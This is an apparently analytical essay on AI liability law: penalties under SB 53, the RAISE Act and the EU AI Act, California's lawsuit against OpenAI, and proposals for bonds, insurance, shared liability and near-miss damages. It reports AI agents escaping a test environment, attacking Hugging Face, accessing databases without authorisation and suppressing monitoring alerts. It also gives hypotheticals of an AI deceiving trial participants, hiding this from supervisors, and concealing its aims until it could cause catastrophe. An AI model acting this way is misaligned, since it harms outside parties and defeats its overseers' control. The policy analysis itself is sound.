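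There is a reasonable case for keeping such a policy flexible, since a rigid promise made in 2023 might have forced the company to spend its effort on safeguards that later turned out not to matter much. The old policy also seems to have had some effect even though no one ever enforced the pause. Anthropic says it led to better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. This is the company's own assessment, but staff plausibly work harder towards a standard their employer would be embarrassed to miss.

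Anthropic paused some of its training half a year after dropping the pledge. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where it runs its models. OpenAI had already committed to a two-week pause in one kind of training after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited a letter, endorsed by both companies, that asked for government help building a way to slow frontier development if necessary.

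So a company can pause without having promised to, if an incident makes carrying on look worse than stopping. But these pauses covered only part of the companies' training, and OpenAI's commitment was for two weeks, so they were a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended halt the old policy could have required. They also came after the harm. A popular commentator on X, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked the companies to pause "proactively" next time.

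### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord could still change behaviour. An outside auditor may find problems that the company would have missed or kept quiet, and breaking a promise made beside the president would be embarrassing. The government could also punish a company that ignored the accord by moving contracts to a competitor. But it would lose the use of that company's models, and with only six signatories it might have few alternatives. If a signatory dismissed its auditor to release a model sooner, the government would have to decide whether to give up that company's models over a promise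 that was not legally binding.

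## What AI developers can be fined in 2026 and what has been enforced

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers used to make this kind of commitment voluntarily. A company that breaks its framework can now be fined up to $1 million. New York, Illinois and the European Union have also set penalties for frontier developers. The American penalties are very small compared with the revenue of the companies they cover.

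### Three state laws

SB 53's penalties apply to a "large frontier developer", which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a company that uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company can owe a penalty for breaking its framework, failing to publish or submit a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or not reporting a critical safety incident. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

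Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. An employee can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, but nobody outside the government can enforce the rest of the law if the attorney general decides not to.

A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this wouldn't stop a developer from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, but it could penalise a developer that ignored the promise while it was still in the framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since they could be fined for breaking any specific commitment they make.

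New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives private parties no right to sue. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

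Illinois's SB 315 sets the same penalty amounts, has the same enforcer and allows no private suits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The bill also included penalties of up to $1,000 a day for failing to file required disclosures, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law.

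Legislators in California and New York had considered much larger penalties. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York then cut its maximums of $10 million and $30 million, a 90% reduction that brought them closer to California's. Harmonising rules can stop states from undercutting each other to attract companies, but in this case it lowered New York's penalties.

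### A percentage of turnover in Europe

Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with €20 million in turnover, that is 75% of a year's sales.

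The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds requested information, gives a misleading answer, or refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. Hiding evidence of a worse violation therefore doesn't lower the maximum fine, though it may lower the chance of being fined.

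Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its response. The fine must be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the violation, so few companies are likely to face the full 3%. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, which makes an appeal slightly risky for a company that only wants to delay payment. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, but the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

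### Proposals to fine developers by the day

New York legislators have proposed a tougher law, RAISE Act 2.0. It would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS. It would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even if the developer had little revenue. It would also require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) adds that the bill could limit the computing power AI companies use.

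US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

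For scale, the table compares each maximum fine with OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI has said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, or about $38,000 a minute.

| Law or bill | Status | Maximum | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | in force | 3% of turnover (about $600M) | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | in force | $1M per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | starts January 2027 | $1M, then $3M per violation | 26 minutes, then 79 |
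| Illinois SB 315 | enacted | $1M, then $3M per violation | 26 minutes, then 79 |
| RAISE Act 2.0, over 30 days | proposed | $30M, then $90M | 13 hours, then 39 |
| Schatz–Warner bill, over 30 days | proposed | $7.5M per violation | 3.3 hours |

Annualised revenue, or run rate, projects revenue from a short recent period over a whole year, and OpenAI's figure is unaudited. The EU calculates its maximum fine from a full year's turnover, and 3% of OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion would be about $392 million.

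A $1 million penalty may be enough to make a company file its reports, which cost little to write, but it is far too small to make a company take an expensive precaution. If a framework requires extra testing that costs $300 million, a company that considers only the penalty would run the tests only if it expected skipping them to lead to at least 300 separate violations, each penalized at the maximum.

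Daily fines come closer to deterring violations than a single capped fine, but they can still be too small. Suppose a company gains $500 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model 90 days earlier. SB 53 would fine it at most $1 million if a court treated the whole episode as one violation. Daily fines under RAISE Act 2.0 would total up to $90 million for a first offender and $270 million for a repeat offender, which still wouldn't deter the company by themselves. A fine of 3% of $20 billion in revenue, or $600 million, would deter it if the company were certain to pay.

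Daily penalties also give a company that is already breaking a rule a reason to stop. Once a developer owes $1 million for failing to publish a document, waiting another month costs it nothing more unless a court counts that month as another violation. Under RAISE Act 2.0, the same month could cost it $30 million.

### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. Mills describes a House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would override state laws on AI development for three years but let states regulate how people deploy and use AI. The draft circulated in June 2026 and was still a discussion draft in early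 October.

SB 53's own text excludes anything that federal law overrides, so any overridden parts would automatically stop applying. State officials are continuing to regulate AI in the meantime. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opposed what he counts as three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). New York opened its registration website for developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

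A draft federal law can weaken a state penalty if developers think it might pass. Suppose a company sees a one-in-three chance that Congress will override the state law before judgment and cancel penalties for past violations. An otherwise certain $1 million penalty then has an expected value of about $667,000. The company also has a reason to prolong the case, since delay gives Congress more time to act.

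A federal law could strengthen deterrence if it set larger penalties than state laws do. The Schatz–Warner bill's penalty of $250,000 a day would exceed SB 53's maximum for a single violation on the fifth day. But a law that overrode state laws for three years without replacing them would remove their penalties while developers trained several generations of models.

### First steps in Brussels and an accusation in California

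The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. This power covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq, though Mills dates them to 1 September. In one set, it asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about complying.

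A developer that receives such a request must either give the Commission evidence or risk a separate fine for withholding it, though answering takes a wealthy developer little more than staff time. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict its sale in the EU. Starting with the missing summaries may also have been sensible, because anyone can check whether a company has published one.

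Within months of the enactment of California's SB 53, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law in connection with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The group could only try to persuade the attorney general to sue.

### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. No court has ruled on his allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

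The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta alleges it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and testing its models, but includes them in its public products. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

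Besides the July attack, the suit covers Bonta's allegations that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to software databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information, and compromised OpenAI's own internal systems. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta later spoke of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks.

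California is suing OpenAI on two legal claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

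Neither of these laws was written for AI. SB 53 may have been a poor fit for the attack itself, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, meaning serious harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. A critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

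Bonta might have had a stronger case under SB 53's other provisions, since he accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements and failing to follow its own internal policies. But SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. Bonta is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, which could cost the company far more than $1 million. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so the state can rely on older laws without giving up the option of using SB 53.

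#### The dispute over information

Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 1 October. In the complaint, he says the company has "thwarted" his investigation and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He says its answers to his subpoenas consisted of public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms.

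If true, this affects more than the present case. The attorney general has to prove what happened inside a private testing environment, and OpenAI has most of the evidence. Withholding it could make a judgment less likely, and so reduce the expected penalty, even after outsiders have detected the attack.

OpenAI describes its conduct differently. When it received the October subpoena, its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company would provide information about the attack and looked forward to continuing to work with Bonta's office. After the suit, he described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart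 from its instructions or goals. OpenAI could have published reports and still withheld records, so both accounts could be partly right.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Pusateri also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has some support, because Anthropic paused some of its training after its own model took unauthorised actions. But a shared problem doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. Suing one company may also influence the rest, but if they respond like the paper mills Shimshack and Ward studied, the suit will have little effect on them until California wins money.

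#### What California wants

California is asking a court to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state is also seeking the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, disgorgement of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

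Disgorgement could be worth much more than the penalties, but it may be hard to calculate. OpenAI was testing the models, and at least one of them wasn't on sale, so the court would have to work out how much the company gained by testing unsafely. One measure might be the money OpenAI saved by not building a better testing environment. Another might be the value of finishing a model sooner, which could reach hundreds of millions of dollars but would be much harder to prove. OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2025, so it could argue that it had no profits to give up.

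At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm that they say ChatGPT caused to children and adults, according to the Associated Press. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation and has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. If Florida wins a penalty against Altman and OpenAI doesn't reimburse him, someone who made the decisions will bear part of the loss.

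### What counts as one violation?

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and has kept the option of adding others. The total OpenAI might owe is hard to estimate because it depends on how the court counts violations.

| What the court counts as one violation | Violations | Penalty per defendant | Penalty for both |
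|---|---|---|---|
| The whole attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the attack | about 700 | $1.75M | $3.5M |
| Each misled user, if there were one million | 1,000,000 | $2.5B | $5B |

If the court counted the 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every 11 minutes at a revenue of $20 billion a year. Counting agents would make the total larger but seems a strange way to measure wrongdoing, because a company could reduce its penalty by giving the same task to fewer, more capable agents. Counting users is a better fit for the allegation that OpenAI misled the public than for the allegation that it tested its models unsafely. The state would presumably have to show that those users saw the misleading statements. The one million users in the table is only an illustration.

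A small chance of the highest count can affect a company's decision more than the most likely count does. Suppose OpenAI expected to lose the case, with a 90% chance that the court would count incidents and a 10% chance that it would count a million users. The expected penalty would be about $500 million, almost all of it from the less likely outcome. If OpenAI thought the chance of counting users was only 0.1%, the expected penalty would drop to about $5.4 million. The same uncertainty makes it hard for a legislature to know how much deterrence it creates when it writes "$2,500 per violation" into a law.

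SB 53 also leaves open how to count violations. If a developer failed to report 80 critical safety incidents, the attorney general could probably argue for 80 violations and a maximum of $80 million. If the developer ignored one requirement of its framework for a year, a court might find a single violation and limit the penalty to $1 million, or it might find a separate violation for each model released in that time. The framework's wording could affect the count. A promise to "maintain secure testing" sounds like one obligation, but a developer that promised to check the environment before every test could break that promise hundreds of times.

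Legislators can settle much of this in advance by defining the unit. RAISE Act 2.0 would partly do so by charging for each day. A percentage of turnover avoids the problem by setting a maximum that doesn't depend on the number of violations. However, a daily fine would be 90 times as large for a document that is 90 days late as for a three-hour attack, even though the attack could do far more damage. A percentage leaves the regulator to decide how serious each violation was, which makes the fine harder to predict.

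### Does the lawsuit discourage disclosure?

OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot" for the world, the Los Angeles Times reports. The lawsuit might lead other developers to keep quiet about their own incidents. This would make violations harder to detect, because a loss of control during testing may leave no trace outside the company.

A company that considers only its own costs will disclose an incident if

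cost of disclosing < chance of discovery × cost of discovery.

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $20 million in legal fees and lost customers, and there is a 10% chance that someone else would reveal it if the company stayed silent. Disclosure would be cheaper only if being found out cost more than $200 million. If being found out costs the same $20 million plus SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to report, the expected cost of silence is 10% of $21 million, or $2.1 million. The company therefore stays silent, even if the law requires it to report.

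The attack on Hugging Face was different because the victim already knew about it. Since discovery was certain, silence would have cost the company in this example $21 million, so it would have disclosed the attack to save $1 million. Lawsuits over attacks on outsiders are therefore unlikely to discourage much disclosure. The better reply to the objection is that Bonta is also suing over misleading assurances and complains that OpenAI withheld records. If a court penalised OpenAI for this, other developers would have more reason to be honest.

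The objection is stronger for incidents that no outsider has noticed. Bonta uses OpenAI's statements against it, including the figure of more than 80 losses of control. The Associated Press reports that he also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers need that sort of research, but a lawyer at one of them who read the complaint might well advise publishing less of it.

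California and New York already try to encourage reporting by exempting incident reports from their public-records laws, so a developer can tell the state about an incident without immediately telling its customers. But customers and competitors can't react to incidents they don't know about, which removes some of the informal penalties that might otherwise deter careless testing. California will publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027, which should help researchers more than customers choosing between developers. Confidentiality also does little to encourage reporting of incidents outside the narrow legal definition, because companies don't have to report them. Most of OpenAI's 80 incidents may fall outside that definition.

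Whistleblowers can give a company more reason to disclose by making discovery more likely. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. If this raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the company in the example would disclose if being found out cost it only $40 million, but still not if it cost $21 million.

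States could close that gap by seeking much smaller penalties for incidents a company reports promptly than for those it hides. Forgiving reported incidents entirely would go too far, because a developer whose agents attacked ten companies could avoid any penalty by reporting each attack. A 50% discount on a large fine would preserve most of the incentive to report an attack and still leave an incentive to prevent it. But on a $2,500 penalty, the discount would save the company only $1,250.

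## Securing payment before the harm

California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation, an amount OpenAI takes in about every four seconds. But the company couldn't come close to paying for a $16 trillion pandemic. Several legal scholars have therefore looked for ways to charge developers before a disaster happens, or to make their competitors share the cost.

Governments already require companies in some other dangerous industries to post bonds, which they forfeit if they break the rules. Some of the best evidence on how bond requirements change companies' behaviour comes from the Texas oil industry.

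### Bonds for Texas oil wells

When an oil well stops producing, its operator should plug it with cement to protect the groundwater. Many Texas operators were so small that they could go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. According to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed for oil and gas violations in 2001 and 2002, most often because the company had closed and had no assets.

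In June 2001, the legislature required every operator to post a bond. Before then, operators with clean records could pay $100 a year instead. Almost all operators with bonds chose surety bonds, in which an insurer promises to pay the state for damage that a bankrupt operator leaves behind. The insurer charges an annual premium, and if it has to pay the state, it can demand the money back from the operator. A $25,000 bond could cover up to ten wells. At a premium of 2%, a safe operator would pay $500 a year for it. A risky one might pay 15%, or $3,750, and also have to provide collateral.

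Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the requirement. The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each operator had to comply only when its annual licence came up for renewal, in a month the regulator had assigned. Boomhower could therefore compare similar operators whose renewals fell just before and just after the change. The table shows the share of operators that left the industry in each 12-month period, using estimates from the paper's online appendix.

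| Operators | Year before the rule | Year it took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Few operators left the following year, so some that closed because of the rule might have closed soon anyway. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the production that small operators gave up.

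Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that they fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. Shavell's model predicts this difference, because large companies could already pay for their own violations. Departing operators also left behind 65% fewer unplugged wells per lease.

Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. Bonds probably explain only part of this decline. Before the reform, the small operators that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas accounted for about 40% of blowouts. Even if they had stopped having blowouts, the total would have fallen by less than it did. The estimate also starts in June 2001, nine months before anyone had to comply.

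If an insurer can observe an operator's precautions, it can charge careful operators less, which gives them a reason to be careful. If it can't, the premium works like a tax. It drives out operators that are profitable only because someone else pays for their accidents, but gives the rest no new reason to take care. The closures in Texas are clear evidence that premiums drive out such operators, but it is harder to tell how much the surviving operators improved.

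A bond also has to be large enough to cover the harm. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) puts the cost of plugging a typical well at $22,000 to $180,000. At the lower figure, plugging ten wells would cost $220,000, almost nine times the $25,000 bond that Texas introduced. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* found that the bonds of large oil and gas companies that went bankrupt between 2018 and 2020 covered less than 20% of the companies' own estimates of their environmental liabilities.

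Companies can also transfer their liabilities to other companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that oil companies often transfer low-earning wells, which tend to go to companies with lower revenue. Recently transferred wells are five percentage points less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly sell an old model to a company with few assets, so any bond requirement should also apply to the new owner.

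### Bonds and insurance for AI developers

Suppose a regulator required a developer to deposit $10 billion in cash, which it would forfeit if it released a model without the required tests. The developer could still appeal, as Meta and Google do in Ireland, but it would gain nothing from delay because the state would already have the money. The main drawback is the cost to developers that obey the rules. If the developer could earn 20% a year on its money and the state paid 5% interest, the deposit would cost $1.5 billion a year.

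A surety bond at a 2% premium would cost only $200 million a year. But the developer would keep its $10 billion until the insurer had paid the state and demanded repayment. If the insurer didn't have to pay until an appeal was over, appealing could be worthwhile again.

The Texas evidence applies best to small AI companies. The largest oil companies hardly responded to the rule, and a developer with $210 billion can already pay for most accidents. A developer with $500 million is more like a small oil operator. If it had to buy a $5 billion bond at a 15% premium, it would owe $750 million a year and would have to close or convince the insurer that it was safer.

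Oil insurers could look at an operator's finances and accident record, but AI insurers have much less information, especially about kinds of accidents that have never happened. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, noted that the public record didn't show whether frontier developers had liability insurance at all. In October 2025, Friedman still described commercial insurance against AI catastrophes as something that might become available. Meanwhile, some insurers were preparing to stop covering smaller AI risks. From January 2026, American insurers could use standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

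In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that legislatures require developers to carry insurance, with the required cover rising as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increase. A developer could release a model only if it found an affordable policy or persuaded investors to set aside enough money to cover the risk. An insurer would then have a veto over the release, and it loses money if the model is dangerous but gains little if the model makes the developer rich. Developers would also pay for the risk as soon as they deployed a system, whether or not an accident happened.

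This works only if the premium depends on what the developer does. In the earlier example, a $300 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. If an insurer covers the whole loss and prices it accurately, the precaution reduces the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the developer takes it. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, it charges the same premium regardless. The developer then saves nothing by taking the precaution and skips it, even if the developer could have paid for the accident and would have taken the precaution without insurance.

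Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers usually cap what they will pay, and that some researchers think insurers' influence on their customers' safety is overstated. If the cap is $5 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $10 billion or $10 trillion. A government could require a higher cap, but if no insurer would sell such a policy, only developers with very rich investors could release new models.

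### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and takes the idea from state guaranty associations, which make American insurance companies contribute when one of them becomes insolvent.

Each company's contribution would depend on the risk it is estimated to pose, based on its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a developer with $200 billion causes $500 billion of harm, and the formula requires a competitor to cover 30% of the $300 billion the developer can't pay, or $90 billion. If the competitor thinks there is a 1% chance of this each year, its expected cost is $900 million a year, and it should be willing to spend up to $450 million a year to halve the chance.

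The company that causes the disaster still loses $200 billion, so the scheme doesn't directly give it a new reason to be careful. Any additional deterrence must come from its competitors. Friedman expects them to share safety techniques, agree on common standards and pay for outside audits. They might also set up a joint insurance fund, as many of the largest American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members with better safety practices. Developers know far more about each other's technology than a regulator does, and they can act faster.

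However, developers may have little power over a competitor that refuses to cooperate. A developer can't order a rival to delay a release, and a company that expects to win the market may not need the joint fund. The law would probably have to give developers some right to inspect each other's safety work, which rivals would be reluctant to allow because it could reveal trade secrets.

#### Collusion and careful companies

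Competitors that meet to discuss safety could also agree to raise prices or keep a new company out of the market. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A narrow exemption might be reasonable, but a regulator should be able to read the agreements, because delaying dangerous models could be good for safety and also very profitable for companies whose older models stay on sale.

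Shared liability also gives companies a common interest in avoiding judgments. If a court finds one developer liable for $500 billion, all of them have to pay, so they might help fund its defence or keep quiet about evidence of its negligence. Companies gain from exposing a careless competitor before an accident, but afterwards they gain if nobody can prove that the competitor was at fault.

Making a careful company pay for a careless one also seems unfair. Friedman would charge safer companies less, but computing power and revenue are poor measures of care. A company that doubled its spending on safety would still owe the same share, and a reckless company with a smaller model would owe less than the careful one. A better formula would include audit results, though developers would then dispute the audits.

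The scheme could also make a developer more careless if it expected competitors to pay for its accidents. Friedman's simplest solution is for competitors to pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. But he worries that bankrupting a developer might destroy useful safety research or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology. Competitors could instead start paying earlier and treat the money as a loan. Even if the scheme still encourages some carelessness, Friedman argues, it gives competitors a stronger reason to watch each other than they have now, when the public bears the cost.

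Even if the whole industry shared liability, it couldn't pay for the worst harms. Five developers with $210 billion each could together pay $1.05 trillion, about 6.6% of the pandemic's $16 trillion cost. They might have much less if the disaster made customers and investors abandon AI.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident shows that one could have happened. Courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss in the smaller accident. The developer would still be solvent and the courts would still be working, so someone could collect the damages.

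Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants become seriously ill and suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was

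0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer would pay $2.01 billion.

The $2 billion matches the expected harm only if a developer that takes this risk is certain to face such a judgment. If only one such deployment in ten leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk with an expected harm of $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion to make the developer's expected payment equal the expected harm.

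| Chance of a near-miss judgment | Punitive damages needed | Could a developer with $210B pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2B | yes |
| 10% | $20B | yes |
| 1% | $200B | only just |
| 0.1% | $2T | no |

At the bottom of the table, the damages exceed what the developer has, which is the problem they were supposed to solve.

#### Can courts do this?

American courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI accidents. They are also reluctant to award many times the victim's loss because of the constitutional right to due process. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil replies that state courts can change the malice or recklessness requirement, and that legislatures could do so sooner and more clearly. Trout objects that this would be a major change to all of tort law and might still violate the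 Constitution, which a state law can't override.

Juries would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If one jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% and another at 2%, the damages would be $200 million or $20 billion for the same conduct. Trout thinks such awards would be so unpredictable that a company might do better to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk, including a regulator's safety rules, relies on some estimate of that risk. A jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed, so it has more information than the regulator had. This is a good argument for using evidence from accidents, but a regulator can correct a wrong estimate for everyone, while each new jury has to make its own from scratch.

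#### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil concedes that a developer has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe if it is confident that no near miss will come first. For example, an AI system that hid its aims until it could do enormous damage might cause no smaller accident beforehand. He sees no strong reason to think such cases are likely, but compulsory insurance would help with them because the developer would pay premiums before any accident happened.

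Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk. In the clinical trial, the developer could block the system from contacting patients while leaving it just as willing to deceive. The developer would avoid the lawsuit and the punitive damages, and everyone else would lose a warning. Weil, who also acknowledges this possibility, would award the damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also make the large one less likely. That should remove much of the reward for a superficial fix, but it gives the jury another difficult question to decide.

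The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that near misses happen. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI and a jury found that the testing behind the attack had carried a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Under Weil's approach, OpenAI would owe $1 billion in punitive damages, compared with civil penalties of as little as $5,000 in California's lawsuit. The 0.1% figure is invented, and lawyers would fight hard over the real one. But even at 0.001%, the award would be $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

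### Should tort law come first?

Weil's article was a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who think tort law should fill gaps until the government has proper safety rules and then support those rules. They argue that courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and that companies would find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency. A developer that ignored safety rules would also risk a lawsuit as well as a fine, because courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence.

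But victims have to show what caused their loss. Someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI system, let alone which one. Most lawsuits settle before a judgment, so courts might take many years to decide what developers owe. Van der Merwe and colleagues also expect a version of the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins the auction. The developers that release the most dangerous models may be those that most underestimate the danger, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that doesn't expect an accident.

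Weil answers most of this by asking legislatures to act early. Under a clear law, developers could know what they would owe before any case reached a court, and an insurer could refuse to cover an overconfident company. He also argues that regulators can require only the precautions they already know about, while strict liability gives developers a reason to invent better ones. This argument is strong because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe. But it depends on developers expecting to pay, so it is weakest for catastrophes that leave nobody to collect damages.

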